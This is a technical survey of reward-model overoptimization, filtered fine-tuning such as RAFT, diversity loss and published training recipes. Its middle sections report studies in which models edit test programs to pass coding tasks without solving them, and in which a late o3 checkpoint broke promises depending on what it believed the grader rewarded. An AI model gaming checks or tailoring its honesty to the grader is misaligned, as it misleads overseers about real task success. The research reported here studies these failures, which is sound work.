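Finding the point at which a rising reward stops meaning better outputs would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. In each of 100,000 pairs of outputs, they labeled the one with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against a proxy and used the gold score to measure how much its outputs had improved.

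They compared best-of-n sampling with PPO, which ran without a KL penalty in the main experiments. Under both, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ for the distance from the starting policy, two curves fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

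The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how much real quality the proxy captures at first, and $\beta$ measures how quickly its errors come to dominate. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and the formula correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$.

The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and the reinforcement-learning curve at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. If we divide each curve's $d$ and reward by their values at its peak, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ drop out.

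| KL divergence, relative to its value at the peak | Share of the peak gain, best-of-n | Share of the peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 | −195% | 0% |

### Why equal KL divergence need not mean equal damage

Neither the table nor a plot of gold score against KL divergence shows which method is safer, because KL divergence counts every change to the policy, including changes that have nothing to do with the reward. For example, if a policy learns to open every answer with a greeting it used to choose 1 percent of the time, that adds $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats, to the KL divergence without making the answers better or worse. The best of 270 samples lies equally far from the starting policy. The table could therefore wrongly suggest that reinforcement learning is safer, and the plot could wrongly suggest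 the reverse, because PPO needed far more KL to reach the same gold score.

PPO accumulates such changes because each update starts from the result of the last one. Gao and colleagues found that PPO's KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, whereas that of best-of-n grows only with $\log n$. They concluded that KL should not be used to compare how much different methods optimize. The two methods looked much more alike when they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead. PPO at first needed a larger proxy gain than best-of-n for the same gain in gold score, but it reached a higher peak gold score.

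These experiments tested best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model unchanged, rather than fine-tuning on the selected samples. The number of samples that best-of-n needs rises steeply with distance from the original model, from about 400 per prompt at 5 nats to more than a billion at 20. Repeated fine-tuning can get that far with far fewer samples, since by the $n^M$ rule six perfectly learned rounds with 32 samples each would also reach about 20 nats. Real rounds move the policy less than that, but each round of RAFT builds on the previous one, as in PPO, so the best-of-n curve is a poor guide to how RAFT behaves after many rounds.

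### What later work changed

It was unclear whether the two curves differ because of the objectives or because of PPO. Yang and colleagues proved that best-of-n approaches the best possible policy at a given KL divergence. An ideal optimizer would therefore produce nearly the same policy as best-of-n, which suggests that PPO's extra KL comes from inefficient training. However, the proof relies on strong simplifications, and the OpenAI team used mostly default PPO settings.

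Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for DPO and related methods, measured by GPT-4's judgements instead of a gold score. The formula used for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic curve. A correction for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

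Gao and colleagues had found that more comparisons helped, but they had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They model the rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If training uses $M$ comparisons and allows a KL divergence of $K$, the real gain is at most

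$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit is the one that applies to every policy. The second follows because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and no method can use them to do better than pick the best relevant one. Once $K$ exceeds the second limit, further optimization can add no real reward, however clever the algorithm. Doubling the number of comparisons extends the useful range by only about 0.7 nats.

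The test of the formula used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and increased the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold reward grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which rises by only 40 percent over that range. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$ fitted far worse. For the smallest proxy, the data could not distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. The pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the preference labels.

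It also held for both best-of-n and an idealized form of KL-penalized reinforcement learning, which Aouad and colleagues computed by reweighting 8,192 samples per prompt. They trained no policy, so the result doesn't cover the errors of real training. For the objectives at least, the amount of preference data limits performance, and the choice between selection and reinforcement learning hardly affects that limit.

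Fresh comparisons may help more than a larger initial set. If developers divide a run into $k$ equal stretches and retrain the reward model before each one, the reinforcement-learning formula predicts a final gain of

$$k\cdot\frac dk\Big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\Big)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k.$$

The last term is the benefit of retraining. Gao and colleagues derived this by assuming that the constants stay the same in every stretch, and they did not test it. It agrees with the suggestion from the ReST translation experiments to collect new human judgements between rounds of sampling.

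### Whether inspecting the kept samples prevents hacking

Dong and colleagues argue that RAFT makes reward hacking easier to control, because developers can monitor the filtered dataset and stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's flaws. As evidence, they report that a drop in variety led them to discover that their reward model favored emoji. Rare faults in the data are harder to notice than widespread ones, and they can still do damage.

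Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, measured the effect of rare hacks. Their models had to write a formula that reaches a target number, and a test program checked the result. The models could also edit the test program or the problem itself, so they could pass without solving the original problem. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 16,000 sample solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test, as is common practice. About 1.2 percent of these were hacks, typically written when o4-mini had failed to find a solution.

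After fine-tuning on this data, the models almost never hacked. The team then trained them with GRPO, using the same test as the reward, and several began to exploit it within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up hacking in more than 96 percent of its answers, while Llama-3.1-8B kept solving the problems without hacking. Without the fine-tuning stage, only two of eight models learned to hack during GRPO. The hacking also carried over to HumanEval, where an AI judge flagged 38 percent of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing solutions as hacks, up from 3 percent for the original model.

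Inspecting the fine-tuning data for hacks works if it is thorough. When Khalifa and colleagues removed every hack before fine-tuning, hacking stayed near zero throughout GRPO, and the model solved about 78 percent of the problems without hacking, more than under any other remedy they tried. But they could check every solution against the true answer. Without such a check, a person who reads 100 random samples from data with 1.2 percent hacks has a 30 percent chance of seeing none.

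The samples in this experiment came from a stronger model, so the results are only indirect evidence about a policy that trains on its own outputs. But the filter would have the same weakness in RAFT. When the policy can't solve a problem legitimately, every sample that passes the test is a hack. A rule that keeps one passing sample per problem would then give that hack as much weight as a genuine solution to another problem.

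### Hacking after training on clean answers

A model can learn to hack from a dataset that contains no hacks. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that included one incorrect test case. A solution could pass every test only by treating that case as an exception, which counted as a hack. When the model was instructed to pass the tests no matter what, 28 percent of the sampled solutions were hacks. The researchers then selected honest solutions from ten attempts per problem, filtered them again with an AI judge and checked them by hand, which left 146 examples.

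After fine-tuning on these examples without the instruction, the model hacked more often than before on new problems of the same kind. The likely cause is the reasoning that preceded the honest answers, since fine-tuning raises the probability of the whole text, including the reasoning. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, and in about a third the model stated an intention to pass them. In one, it considered working around the tests' incorrect expectations before deciding to implement the correct logic first.

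When Azarbal and colleagues kept the original instruction in the training prompt as a control, hacking fell, as one would expect from training on honest answers. Ordinary RAFT also samples and trains with the same prompt, so the result without the instruction has limited relevance to it. The risk is greater for methods that change the prompt between sampling and training, such as STaR, which generates reasoning with the correct answer as a hint and then deletes the hint. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less after either kind of training, but every model hacked more after training without the instruction than after training with it.

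Azarbal and colleagues tested one kind of coding task and don't believe that this mechanism explains hacking in today's leading models. They agreed with readers that training on the answers without the reasoning would be a valuable check. Hu, Wright and colleagues present related preliminary evidence from Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Training on documents that discussed the model Claude's tendency to hack, but contained no examples of hacking, could raise or lower its hacking. Inspection therefore has to cover the reasoning and the prompt as well as the final answer.

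### Models that learn to please the grader

A model may also learn more generally to work out what the grader rewards and produce it. As long as the grader rewards what developers intend, the model behaves exactly like one that shares their aims. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished these two kinds of model by changing what the model believed. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents with the roles reversed. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise and breaking it to finish a coding task.

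They applied this test to checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model's honesty depended largely on what it thought the grader would reward. This effect may not be universal, since *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, applied the method to the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning with verifiers and did not find the effect. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that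 make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to strengthen the tendency to please the grader, because following the grader's preferences scores well across many kinds of tasks.

Nobody seems to have run the same test on a model trained only by filtered fine-tuning. There is no strong reason to expect such a model to avoid the effect, because with rewards of 1 or 0, fine-tuning on the successes in a fresh batch takes the same step as REINFORCE. It therefore also reinforces any reasoning about the grader that helped an answer succeed. Filtered fine-tuning usually involves fewer updates and fewer fresh samples, which might weaken the effect. Researchers could train two copies of the same model to equal accuracy, one with RAFT and one with GRPO, and run the test of Højmark and colleagues on both.

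### How much variety each approach loses

Researchers measure variety by the policy's entropy, the number of distinct outputs, or pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Only pass@k shows whether the lost variety was useful. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. Its pass@1 is 10 percent, and its pass@256 is almost 100 percent. If training makes it solve five of the problems every time and the other five never, pass@1 rises to 50 percent and pass@256 falls to 50 percent.

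Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, argue that policy gradients cause such losses through the reverse KL divergence, which barely penalizes a policy for dropping good answers. They start from an explicit target, the base model with its wrong answers removed and the relative probabilities of the correct ones unchanged. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of correct samples from the base model approaches this target through the forward divergence. Their method, α-DPG, can be set anywhere between the two. Apart from a baseline and a cap, it weights a correct answer by

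$$\left(\frac{\pi^{+}(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\right)^{1-\alpha},$$

where $\pi^+$ is the target, and gives a wrong answer no weight. Here $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1, unrelated to the constant in the over-optimization curves. The next table shows the weights for two correct proofs when the target gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 but the policy has drifted to 0.99 and 0.01.

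| Setting | Weight of the common proof | Weight of the rare proof |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha=0$ (forward KL) | 0.91 | 10 |
| $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.95 | 3.2 |
| $\alpha=0.9$ | 0.99 | 1.3 |
| $\alpha$ close to 1 (REINFORCE) | 1 | 1 |

Low values of $\alpha$ make the model more likely to produce a proof it rarely samples, while REINFORCE treats the rare and common proofs alike and samples the common one 99 times as often. Kruszewski and colleagues tested the method in Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. Low values of $\alpha$ gave the best pass@256 of all the methods they compared, and high values gave the best pass@1. Developers can adjust this trade-off, but no single setting is best on both measures.

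The protection that Kruszewski and colleagues describe applies to a single round of selection from the base model, as in RFT. It therefore doesn't conflict with the experiments in which RAFT++ lost entropy faster than GRPO, and in which training on correct answers alone lowered pass@256 on MATH. Those methods kept drawing new samples from the trained policy, which puts them at the REINFORCE end of the table. The protection also requires enough samples. If two correct answers are equally likely and the policy fits four correct samples exactly, there is a one in eight chance that all four are the same answer and the policy permanently loses the other.

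For dialogue, the mixed word counts from the RAFT study are too little evidence to say which approach keeps more useful variety.

### Repeated training on curated outputs

Ferbach and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied what happens when a model trains again and again on outputs that people or a reward model have picked. In the simplest case, the picker sees very many samples and chooses each with a probability proportional to $e^{r}$. If the model learns the result exactly, then after $T$ rounds

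$$p_T(y)\;\propto\;p_0(y)\,e^{T\,r(y)}.$$

This is the exact solution of the RLHF objective with $\beta=1/T$, so each round of curation slightly weakens the KL penalty. The average reward rises towards its maximum, and differences in reward between outputs eventually disappear.

Small biases grow in the same way. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally common, but the reward model scores one 0.2 points higher. The favored answer has a probability of 55 percent after one round and 88 percent after ten. Ferbach and colleagues saw this kind of amplification in experiments on small images.

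Mixing original data into every round stabilizes the process. If half of each training set comes from the original distribution, every output keeps at least half of its original probability, no matter how many rounds follow. ReST and RFT have some of this protection because they include human-written answers, while basic RAFT has none.

### Forgetting earlier abilities

Training on a new task can also damage old skills, as RLHF did in the OpenAI pipeline. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning when both reach the same accuracy on the new task. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the trained and original models, measured on the new task.

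Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning uses fresh samples and learns from bad ones, and either difference could explain this. The researchers compared four methods to separate the two. GRPO uses fresh samples and learns from both good and bad ones. REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 also uses fresh samples but learns only from the good ones. Supervised fine-tuning uses a fixed set of good answers, and SimPO, a relative of DPO, uses fixed pairs of good and bad answers. Models trained with GRPO or REINFORCE stayed closer to the original model and forgot less, so learning from bad samples was not the explanation.

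That is good news for selection, because REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 is fine-tuning on the correct answers in a fresh batch. A fixed set of the model's own correct answers lies between the cases they tested, and here a short calculation helps. If the original model succeeds with probability $p$, then any policy $q$ that gives only correct answers satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi^{+})+\log\frac1p.$$

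The smallest possible value is $\log(1/p)$, and the filtered distribution $\pi^+$ reaches it. For a success rate of 25 percent, that is 1.4 nats. Learning to always give one answer from another source, which the model would have written once in a million attempts, requires 13.8 nats. Training on selected samples from the original model should therefore cause little forgetting, even if the samples are old, as long as the model doesn't overfit to a few of them. Restarting each round from the original model may help for a similar reason, as the better HumanEval score of the ReST-EM model trained this way suggests.

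### Effects of the reward, the algorithm and stale samples

Over-optimization comes from the reward, and it appears with best-of-n sampling, PPO and DPO. The amount of preference data limits the real gain even for an ideal optimizer. Hacks that pass a faulty test have the same cause, since neither a filter nor a policy gradient can distinguish them from correct solutions. A better reward model, a stricter verifier or fresh human judgements would address the cause, while changing the algorithm mainly affects how soon over-optimization appears.

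The loss of variety depends more on the algorithm than on the reward. With the same verifier and fresh samples, training only on correct answers reduces the variety of a policy's outputs faster than GRPO, and training on wrong answers barely reduces it. The reward still contributes, because when outputs score differently, a policy that fully maximizes the score produces only the highest-scoring ones.

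Forgetting depends less on the age of the training samples than on how likely the original model was to produce them. Training on old samples from the original model keeps the policy close to its starting point, which should preserve variety and earlier skills. Old comparisons from another source don't have this effect, and a model trained with DPO on a fixed set of pairs can drift towards outputs that nobody has judged.

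## What developers report about their own models

Developers' technical reports cover much larger models than the controlled experiments, but a developer's choice of method is weaker evidence than a direct comparison with another method. In the early reports, selection was an alternative to PPO. By 2025 it was mainly a stage before, between or after rounds of reinforcement learning, and some developers have since replaced that stage with a form of distillation that needs no filter.

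### WebGPT and the best of 64 answers

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI taught GPT-3 to research questions with a text-based web browser. They fine-tuned the model on about 6,000 human demonstrations and trained a reward model on comparisons between answers. They then tried to raise the reward with PPO and, separately, with best-of-n sampling.

With the 175-billion-parameter model, people preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the fine-tuned model 68 percent of the time. They preferred the PPO model's answers to that same baseline only 58 percent of the time. Nakano and colleagues suggest that making 64 attempts helped because the web is unpredictable, and the model could visit many more sites and judge the results afterwards. Adding PPO to best-of-n sampling brought no significant benefit, so the team left PPO out of its main models.

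By the earlier win-rate formula, the reward model would score the best of 64 answers above a fresh one about 98 percent of the time. People agreed with the reward model far less often, partly because human judges also disagree with each other. The method could also require up to 100 browsing actions per answer, or 6,400 per question. The WebGPT team never fine-tuned its language model on the selected answers.

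### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta fine-tuned its Llama 2 chat models on selected answers. *Llama 2* (2023) describes a series of these models, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, each building on the one before. Until the fourth version, Meta used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning. After that, it ran PPO on the fine-tuned model before drawing new samples.

According to Meta, rejection sampling explores several outputs for each prompt, while PPO generates only one but draws it from the policy as it improves, so the two methods might work well in sequence.

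Only Meta's largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated samples. Meta trained the smaller models on the answers selected from those samples, so for them this stage was distillation rather than self-improvement. Meta also found that the best temperature for drawing 10 to 100 samples from an RLHF-trained model was 1.2 to 1.3. This high setting suggests that training had made the outputs less varied, so sampling needed extra randomness to produce answers with meaningfully different reward scores.

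For Llama 3, Meta paired rejection sampling with DPO instead of PPO. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company usually drew 10 to 30 outputs per prompt and used the one the reward model scored highest for supervised fine-tuning. The samples came from the best checkpoint of the previous round or, for some skills, from the checkpoint strongest at that skill. Changes to the sampling software more than doubled its speed.

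DPO supplies the push against worse outputs that selection lacks, much as the policy-gradient part of J-BOND did for Google's Gemma 1.1.

### DeepSeek-R1: selection between two rounds of reinforcement learning

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, began by training a base model with reinforcement learning alone. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, DeepSeek therefore alternated the two kinds of training:

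1. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. Reinforcement learning with GRPO, mainly on problems with checkable answers.
3. Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, most of them selected from the outputs of the model from step 2.
4. Reinforcement learning on both reasoning problems and general requests.

For the third step, the model wrote several answers to each reasoning problem, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. It also removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions, translation and other tasks. The final dataset had 804,745 examples, including 395,285 in mathematics and 211,129 in programming.

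DeepSeek published scores after every step. In the next table, Aider-Polyglot is a programming benchmark, and AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure chat quality.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

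Fine-tuning in step 3 preserved the mathematical skill from the first round of reinforcement learning and raised the score on the Aider-Polyglot programming benchmark by 19 points. Guo and colleagues attribute the programming gain to the added general text and software engineering data, so it is little evidence about the effect of selecting the model's best outputs. The largest gains in chat came from the second round of reinforcement learning. The table doesn't include a model that skipped step 3, so readers can't tell from it whether the final model would have scored as well without that step.

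DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of that second round, because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking. Slow evaluation also limited reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks. Guo and colleagues proposed rejection sampling as one remedy, since it can score a large batch of outputs before training, so that evaluation doesn't delay every update.

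Lambert reports that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B followed the same recipe.

### Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0: retraining from a clean checkpoint

*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a Tencent model that interprets images and plans actions for robots. It has about 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. Tencent used supervised fine-tuning to give it a basic ability to reason and GRPO to strengthen that ability. The resulting model wrote four answers to each question in a large dataset that had previously contained only short answers.

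Tencent filtered the samples in three ways. The final answer had to pass the same check as in reinforcement learning. A language model rejected reasoning that was illogical, repetitive or poorly grounded in the image. Tencent also favored questions on which the samples agreed, to exclude lucky guesses. About a million examples remained.

The agreement filter probably also favors easy questions. If it required all four answers to be correct, a question the policy answers correctly 90 percent of the time would pass 66 percent of the time, and one it answers correctly half the time would pass only 6 percent of the time. The filter removes bad reasoning, but it may also remove the harder questions, where GRPO had its largest advantage in the number-puzzle experiment.

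Tencent trained the checkpoint from before supervised fine-tuning, rather than the policy that wrote the samples, on the million examples and the remaining short answers. The developers say they added this stage because reinforcement learning is an expensive way to extend reasoning to many more questions, and because the policy's outputs cover only a narrow range by the end of it. They restarted from the earlier checkpoint to transfer the reasoning without that narrowness.

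Tencent then ran another stage of reinforcement learning, training one copy of the model on tasks with graded rewards, such as pointing at an object, and another on tasks with mostly right-or-wrong answers, such as multiple choice. It merged the two copies' weights to produce the released model.

### CUA-Master: fine-tuning until the gains level off

Successful runs can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning. In *CUA-Master*, a university-led team (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to operate desktop software. They broke workflows from online tutorial videos into reusable steps, combined the steps into new tasks with automatic checks, and collected the runs that passed.

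To make use of more failed runs, the software finds the step where a run first went wrong, restores the virtual computer to an earlier state and lets the agent continue with a hint. On tasks that combined 40 steps across three applications, the agent succeeded 49.8 percent of the time with this method, compared with 14.6 percent when it restarted from the beginning with the same number of retries. Like the hints in STaR, the method provides examples of tasks that the agent would seldom complete unaided.

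The team fine-tuned the model in three rounds, which added 63,000, 38,000 and 14,000 tasks. Each round restarted from the same base model and used all the data collected so far, to prevent drift. Once the gains on simpler tasks leveled off, the team switched to a version of GRPO with about 12,000 tasks and eight runs per task. This raised scores by about 15 points on each of two harder benchmarks, OSWorld 2.0 and Agents' Last Exam.

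These gains are consistent with the web-agent experiments, but they can't be attributed to the algorithm alone, because the final stage also involved more sampling and its own selection of tasks. Using the model from each round to prepare the next round's data helped only a little, and stronger outside models produced larger gains. Much of the improvement from fine-tuning therefore seems to depend on knowledge from other models and from the tutorials.

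### Combining specialists

Developers can also train a separate specialist model for each domain, filter the specialists' outputs, and train a single general model on the outputs they keep. DeepSeek built part of the fine-tuning data for its V3 model this way. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that, in a test on an earlier model, data from such specialists clearly improved programming and mathematics scores compared with data containing shorter reasoning, but also made answers much longer.

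*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes using large-scale reinforcement learning to train a specialist model for each of six domains, including mathematics, programming and web search. A general model trained on the specialists' data performed only marginally worse, and further reinforcement learning closed the gap. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) lists Qwen3.5-Omni as another model that learned from domain-expert models.

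*MintAct* (2026) describes training specialist models for phones, desktop computers, websites and visual tools, then using an AI judge to keep only their successful runs. This left about 37,800 phone runs, 21,000 desktop runs, 7,000 web runs and 24,000 visual-tool runs. The developers then trained one model on these runs to replace the four specialists. Each domain supplied a quarter of the training examples, so a web run had about five times as much influence as a phone run. This stage improved performance in every domain.

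### Distillation without a filter

In 2026, several developers turned to on-policy distillation. The general model, or student, writes the answers, and a specialist calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the loss as

$$L(\theta)=\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\big),$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is a specialist and $w_i$ its weight. This is the reverse KL divergence, whereas fine-tuning on a specialist's outputs minimizes the forward one. Because the specialist provides a target for every token, training needs no check on the final answer, and even a failed attempt is useful.

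DeepSeek used more than ten specialist models, each trained by fine-tuning and GRPO. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach with twelve specialists, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes it with seven. The Motif developers switched off the verifier's rewards during this stage.

Motif 3 learned from its specialists using only the probability of the token the student had chosen, whereas DeepSeek used the probabilities of all possible tokens. Suppose the student gives two tokens equal probability and the specialist gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The KL divergence is 0.22, but an estimate from a single sampled token is either −0.47 or 0.92. DeepSeek considers such estimates noisy enough to make training unstable. But its model's vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, so DeepSeek had to write special software to avoid storing a probability for each one at every position.

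DeepSeek's reasons for combining skills have also changed. For V3.2, it trained all domains in one stage of reinforcement learning, to balance them and to avoid the forgetting that separate stages can cause. For V4, it replaced that stage with distillation, saying that mixed reinforcement learning and merging weights often reduce performance. DeepSeek gives no direct comparison to support either explanation. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) provides some support for the claim about merging. Adding the weight changes of a mathematics specialist and a programming specialist produced a model that did worse on AIME 2025 than the mathematics specialist. Tencent nevertheless merged its two robot specialists, so the effect of merging may depend on how much the specialists differ.

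### Filters inside reinforcement learning

Developers also filter the problems and samples they use for reinforcement learning. For one group of V3.2's agent tasks, DeepSeek kept only those that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417. Tencent chose problems near the limit of the model's ability and ignored groups of answers with identical rewards. These filters remove problems that give GRPO no training signal, much as Reinforce-Rej does.

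V3.2's training also drops a wrong answer if the policy has changed too much since generating it, but keeps correct answers of the same age. DeepSeek explains that a model learns most from its own mistakes, but that mistakes from a very different policy can mislead it. DeepSeek found that dropping these answers made some training runs more stable. The more outdated a batch becomes, the closer this version of GRPO comes to training on correct answers alone. Le Roux and colleagues gradually reduce the weight of outdated mistakes for the same reason.

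### Samples from other developers' models

Smaller teams often fine-tune on selected outputs from another developer's model, which is distillation, as it was for the smaller Llama 2 models. *Marathoner* (2026) had Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 attempt 53,000 tasks with each of three agent programs, kept 40,820 successful runs (about 26 percent of the total), and used them to fine-tune a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model.

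*K2-Horizon* (2026) is an exception to the general preference for filtering. Its developers added a fine-tuning stage after reinforcement learning for three of their models, using runs generated mainly by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. For part of this stage, they used all the runs, including failed ones. They may have kept the failed runs because a strong model can take many sensible actions even in a run that fails.

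### What the recipes can and cannot establish

The reports suggest that reinforcement learning improves the policy, and that selecting from the policy's outputs then produces a dataset that developers can inspect, rebalance and use to train a different model. This is consistent with the controlled experiments. But these recipes are weak evidence that selection is necessary or the best way to produce such a dataset.

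The main problem with these reports is a lack of ablations, experiments that repeat the training with one part removed. Tencent's model averaged 65.6 percent on 38 benchmarks, compared with 57.2 percent for its small predecessor. But it also had a new architecture, more data and several new training stages, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from the million selected examples.

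Even published comparisons between stages or methods can mislead if the baseline is poor. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) revisited four studies comparing on-policy distillation with supervised fine-tuning. Tuning the supervised baseline raised its scores by 1.3 to 6.9 points. Training only on correct or successful outputs from the specialist or larger model changed the scores by a further 7.0, 4.4, 0.6 and −0.8 points, although these runs also differed in data or training budget. Some of the reported advantage of on-policy distillation may therefore come from weak baselines, and developers who fine-tuned on filtered outputs instead may have lost less performance than the original studies implied.

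Practical constraints also affect the choice of method. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) explains that the developers spent most of their computing time on pretraining, which left room for only a short stage of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek already had software for large-scale sampling and extended it to handle many specialists. A team without such software, or the engineers to maintain it, might reasonably prefer to filter a model's outputs and use ordinary fine-tuning on the best ones, even if the resulting model were slightly worse.

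The recipes also aren't independent of each other. Tencent says it based its selection stage on DeepSeek's work, and Yu and colleagues adapted another team's reinforcement-learning framework. Several developers may be using the same method only because one successful model was influential. Most of the detailed reports also come from developers who release their models' weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose much less about how they train their strongest models, so the role of selection in those systems is unknown.
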